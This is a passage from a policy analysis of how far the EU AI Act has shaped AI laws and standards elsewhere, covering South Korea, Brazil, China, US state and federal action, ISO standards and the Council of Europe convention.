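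Crum also found the Act too open-ended to serve as a global standard. Much of it requires companies to assess risks and document their choices without specifying what result they must reach. It leaves the detail to standards bodies and codes that companies help to write. Crum thought a better description was "experimentalist governance", in which governments try different rules, watch the results and borrow what works.

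The divisibility argument is convincing for applications, and Siegmann and Anderljung accepted much of it when they discussed hiring software. It is weaker for the most advanced models, because that market is still concentrated and a change made during training can reach very many users. Nagrath cites a count of only 12 developers whose models have probably passed the Act's threshold for systemic risk.

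The point about procedure partly supports a Brussels Effect. A vague law is difficult for another government to copy, but a company can apply a risk management process to all its products at little extra cost. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore thought such requirements were among the most likely to spread. They would also count some of what Crum calls experimentalism as a Brussels Effect, because their definition does not require the EU to act alone.

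The clearest disagreement is over medical devices. Crum wrote that companies can easily vary AI between markets when it is part of a device, but the only example given was Engler's remark about smartphone apps, and Engler expected a clear effect on medical devices. Siegmann and Anderljung had the better argument, since a manufacturer that changes a device for one market may have to repeat expensive safety studies. But Tesla's Autopilot shows that a company can sell the same hardware everywhere and vary the software. Medical device makers could do the same if regulators let them switch off a feature without new studies.

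## Whether other governments adopted similar laws

Siegmann and Anderljung described four channels through which the EU's AI rules could shape other governments' laws (the de jure effect).

| Channel | How it works | Their rating for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | A government copies EU rules because it expects them to serve its own goals | Likely the most influential |
| Multilateralism | EU ideas enter international standards, treaties and negotiations | Plausible |
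| De facto | Companies that already follow EU rules lobby other governments to adopt them | Uncertain |
| Conditionality | The EU rewards equivalent rules, for example with easier trade | Implausible |

The de facto channel had only one clear precedent. European companies bound by an EU environmental management scheme campaigned to spread it, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) copied it in a 1996 standard. The heads of Alphabet and Apple later called for an American GDPR, but Siegmann and Anderljung could not tell whether such statements led to real lobbying. They rated conditionality implausible because the draft AI Act had no equivalent to the GDPR's adequacy decisions. Elsewhere in the report, they said only that they were unsure about conditionality.

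To test whether the EU had helped cause a foreign law, Siegmann and Anderljung proposed looking at who acted first and how EU ideas reached the lawmakers. They added that a law can influence other countries while still a draft, so the date to compare against is April 2021, when the Commission published its proposal.

### South Korea

South Korea is the clearest example. Its lawmakers introduced a forerunner of the AI Basic Act on 1 July 2021, ten weeks after the EU proposal. The National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024, and it has applied since 22 January 2026. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) is a participant's account of how the law came about, written by Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University. The science ministry consulted Park immediately after the Commission published its draft, and Park advised against copying it.

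The government had planned an AI law since 2019 and took only its form, a single law covering every sector, from the EU. Park attributes that choice largely to domestic politics. The ministry wanted authority over a technology that other ministries also claimed, and civil society groups wanted EU-style protections.

South Korea's duties for "high-impact" AI resemble the EU's for high-risk systems. Companies must explain results, ensure human supervision and keep documents showing that the system is safe, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table EU AI Act South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025). Siegmann and Anderljung had predicted that these requirements would spread more readily than the rest of the Act. There is also direct evidence that the EU continues to influence South Korea's rules. The ministry says in its guideline on impact assessments that it will revise the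 guideline once the EU issues its own template, so that the two are compatible.

South Korea left out the bans, although civil society groups had asked for them. Only six of the law's 43 articles impose obligations on businesses, according to the International Bar Association's *South Korea hopes to become AI leader*, and most of the others concern government support for the industry. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry announced a one-year grace period for fines and most investigations, and said few current uses apart from highly automated cars would count as high-impact.

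Lawmakers took the law's term "high-impact" from a Canadian bill, and its safety duties for the most advanced models draw partly on SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

The ministry's guidelines then changed whom the law protects. When a company buys AI software to screen job applicants, the EU Act protects the applicants by giving duties to both the developer and the employer. The Korean guidelines treat the employer as a "user" whom the developer must protect. The applicants get little beyond an impact assessment that companies need only try to carry out. Park blames careless drafting and the ministry's wish to spare ordinary businesses.

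The lobbying does not fit the de facto channel well, because companies wanted the parts of the EU model that suited them. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft, OpenAI and others, asked the ministry in 2025 not to require outside certification. It also asked for a clearer division of duties between developers and the businesses that use their systems, which the EU law already has. Park adds that the government considered the companies' views carefully, partly because of the alliance with the United States and worries about trade barriers. Siegmann and Anderljung had discussed trade pressure as a way for the EU to spread its rules, but here it favoured looser ones.

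Amendments to the law that took effect on 21 July require public bodies to consider AI products first when buying, while industry remains concerned about the criteria for high-impact AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). 심 (2026) reported in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* that Amazon's cloud business praised the Korean approach in October as a reference for other countries. A country that followed the Korean approach would be copying the EU indirectly, with most of the penalties removed.

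### Brazil and other countries

The EU has influenced AI lawmaking in Brazil, but Brazil has not yet passed an AI law. In 2022 the lawmaker responsible for an AI bill in the lower house said that the EU's efforts were the main inspiration for the proposed changes and that a Senate commission would explicitly consider the EU rules. Siegmann and Anderljung reported this but still expected Brazil to regulate sector by sector, as the lower house's bill did.

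GovAI's 2022 report underestimated the EU's influence in Brazil. The AI bill that Brazil's Senate approved in December 2024 covers all sectors, bans some uses as "excessive risk" and imposes duties on a list of high-risk uses. It also goes beyond the AI Act by requiring payment to copyright holders whose work is used to train AI. According to Park, the lower house was still reviewing the bill in spring 2026. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) still described Brazil as legislating in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, which uses data up to 30 July.

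The evidence that the EU influenced Vietnam's AI law and Chile's AI bill is mostly that they resemble the EU's rules. Vietnam passed a general AI law in December 2025, and it took effect in March 2026. Chile's lower house approved a bill that sorts AI into four risk levels much like the EU's, and the bill was before the Senate in spring 2026. Both came well after the Commission's draft, and Chile's four levels are unlikely to be a coincidence. But without a record of how the drafters worked, EU influence is only probable in both cases.

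Canada's bill, introduced in 2022, lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Japan passed a law in 2025 that promotes AI and relies on guidance instead of penalties. The UK left AI to its existing regulators, as Siegmann and Anderljung had expected. India's government said in November 2025 that it did not need a separate AI law for now.

This pattern broadly supports the report's forecast that a de jure effect would mainly reach countries with less geopolitical power. Most of the leading AI-developing countries on Park's list, including the United States, China, the UK and Israel, chose to regulate by sector or use. South Korea is the main exception.

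Some smaller countries also have reasons to hesitate before adopting similar laws. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) summarises critics' warnings that EU rules may not suit countries with different social norms or little capacity to enforce them. Mok, in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, points to the spread of "digital sovereignty". Many governments now want their own AI models and companies, so they have less reason to follow Europe just because its market is large.

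The EU's rules for general-purpose models have spread least. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions without a frontier AI developer, including the EU. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were binding, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. South Korea has a similar binding duty to assess risks, but Schwab and colleagues count risk assessment separately from model evaluation.

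### China

Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the United States to copy the EU because it had done so before. China had drawn on EU rules for chemicals and data protection, and a former Chinese vice minister of commerce had openly acknowledged borrowing from European competition law. But they saw less room for this on AI, because China was already writing its own rules.

That caution proved more useful than the prediction. China's rules for recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, followed by rules for deepfakes in January 2023 and generative AI that August. Its labelling rules for AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, eleven months before the EU's. A group of Chinese scholars proposed a general AI law in 2024, but Park thinks it is unlikely to be adopted.

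The Commission proposed a disclosure duty for deepfakes nine months before China published its own draft, so the timing allows for EU influence. Siegmann and Anderljung suggested that California's 2018 bot law might have inspired the Chinese duty, but found no evidence either way. The Chinese draft also prohibited content "inciting subversion of State power", a ban with no European model. There is no evidence so far that China has borrowed more from the AI Act than American states have.

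### American states

Siegmann and Anderljung thought EU-style rules were most likely to enter American law through the states. One example is Colorado's 2024 law, which put duties on "developers" and "deployers" of "high-risk" systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending, and required impact assessments. Its vocabulary is close to the EU's, and Colorado passed it five months after EU negotiators reached agreement. But the law mainly aimed to prevent discrimination, a long-standing concern of American law, and it had no equivalent to the EU's conformity assessment. In August 2025, Colorado postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

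The states that acted later mostly regulated the developers of advanced models instead. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of large developers starting in 2028. The AI Act has no such requirement, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315 as the first state law to include one.

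These laws resemble the EU's rules for models with systemic risk but draw mainly on American precedents. One sign is the amount of computation that brings a model under the rules. The EU chose 10^25 operations, while President Biden's October 2023 order on AI used 10^26. SB 1047 also used 10^26 the next year, as do SB 53 and South Korea's decree. Another sign is that California's legal concepts of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents" have no direct counterpart in the EU regime, according to a comparison by Gomez and colleagues that Schwab and colleagues cite.

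"California Effect" describes the frontier laws better than "Brussels Effect" does, although the EU may still have helped. Its Code of Practice came out two months before California's governor signed SB 53. By then, large developers had already agreed to comparable work in Europe, which made it harder to argue that California's requirements were impossible to meet. But the EU and California were also both drawing on safety frameworks that companies had begun publishing in 2023.

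### Washington

Siegmann and Anderljung expected American companies to oppose strict state laws and then, once the laws passed, to seek similar federal laws so that they could follow one set of rules across the country. They called this perhaps the most plausible way for EU-like rules to become federal law.

Companies did appeal to the federal government, but some, including OpenAI in March 2025, asked for protection from state laws. Republicans in Congress then proposed a clause that would have blocked state AI regulation for ten years, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also called for a national framework that would override competing state laws, and the White House sent Congress its recommendations in March 2026. Illinois passed its audit law despite these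 efforts. As Siegmann and Anderljung had predicted, state laws created pressure for a federal rule, but the White House wanted that rule to be less strict than the laws it replaced.

GovAI's prediction that the United States would "most likely not adopt more stringent AI regulations" than the EU seemed correct until June 2026. That month an executive order called for a voluntary system giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of another model at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing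 system in practice.

The forecast failed on control over releases. The AI Act does not require developers to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model, and in its first months of enforcement the Commission sent questions, while the US government had already taken models off the market. The forecast holds up better for ordinary uses of AI, such as hiring, for which the US still has no general federal AI law. Siegmann and Anderljung noticed that Americans discussed AI more in terms of national security than Europeans did. They expected this to go with weaker regulation, but it gave the US government a reason to intervene more forcefully.

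Another country would find the federal controls hard to copy because they depend on officials' discretion and on the developers being based in the country. The controls could still affect people elsewhere if a delay in Washington also delays a model's release abroad. That would be a "Washington Effect", which GovAI's 2022 report described as unlikely.

### International standards and the Council of Europe

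The EU has often shaped ISO's product standards, partly because European countries coordinate their positions better than the decentralised American system does. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this influence could help spread the requirements for high-risk AI to other countries, but warned that China and the United States were paying more attention to AI standards.

So far, much of the borrowing has been by European standards bodies from ISO, the international standards organization. They adopted ISO's standard for AI terminology, and ISO published a management standard for AI in December 2023, while Europe's standards for the AI Act were still unfinished. The European bodies are writing a separate quality management standard because ISO's does not cover what the Act requires. Their work could still influence ISO once it is complete. South Korea's guidelines for high-impact AI draw on the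 AI Act, a Korean standard and a voluntary framework from the US standards agency. Park finds that the risk management parts match the American framework reasonably well.

The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, gave the EU another opportunity to influence other countries' AI laws. Countries outside the Council, including the United States, helped negotiate it. The convention requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used, but a country can join without adopting anything like the AI Act. It has no list of high-risk products and no conformity assessment, and governments can choose how to apply its principles to private companies. Switzerland, for example, plans to draft a law by the end of 2026 to implement the convention, while keeping most of its AI rules specific to each sector.

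The convention's reach is also uneven. Schwab and colleagues note that five of the eleven non-member states that negotiated it were Latin American and none were African. No country from South Asia, Southeast Asia or mainland East Asia took part.

### Whether copying the Act spreads EU values

Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, accept that the AI Act is likely to spread but argue that this could undermine the values it is meant to promote. They point out that the EU has no general power to pass laws protecting fundamental rights, so it based the Act mainly on its power to regulate the single market and wrote it as a product safety law.

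The AI Act follows product safety law in treating risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. This works better for machines that may injure someone than for affronts to a person's dignity, or for many small intrusions that only become serious together. The Act's requirements are also abstract, which leaves companies and private standards bodies to decide much of what they mean. If enough governments copy the Act, and these weaknesses with it, the EU may find it harder to fix them later through treaties. Almada and Radu feared that EU negotiators were already using the Council of Europe convention to spread the Act's approach.

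The convention turned out less like the Act than they feared. Copying a product safety law also leaves a country's other protections in place. South Korea's data protection law, for example, already lets people ask for an explanation of some fully automated decisions, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). Brazil's Senate combined EU-style risk categories with a set of individual rights. In some countries, the realistic alternative to an imperfect copy may be no binding AI law.

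South Korea is still a good example of what worried Almada and Radu, since it adopted much of the EU's structure while giving little protection to people such as job applicants. But the EU's product safety approach does not explain this outcome, because the AI Act protects those applicants and the Korean ministry chose to treat their prospective employer as the party needing protection.
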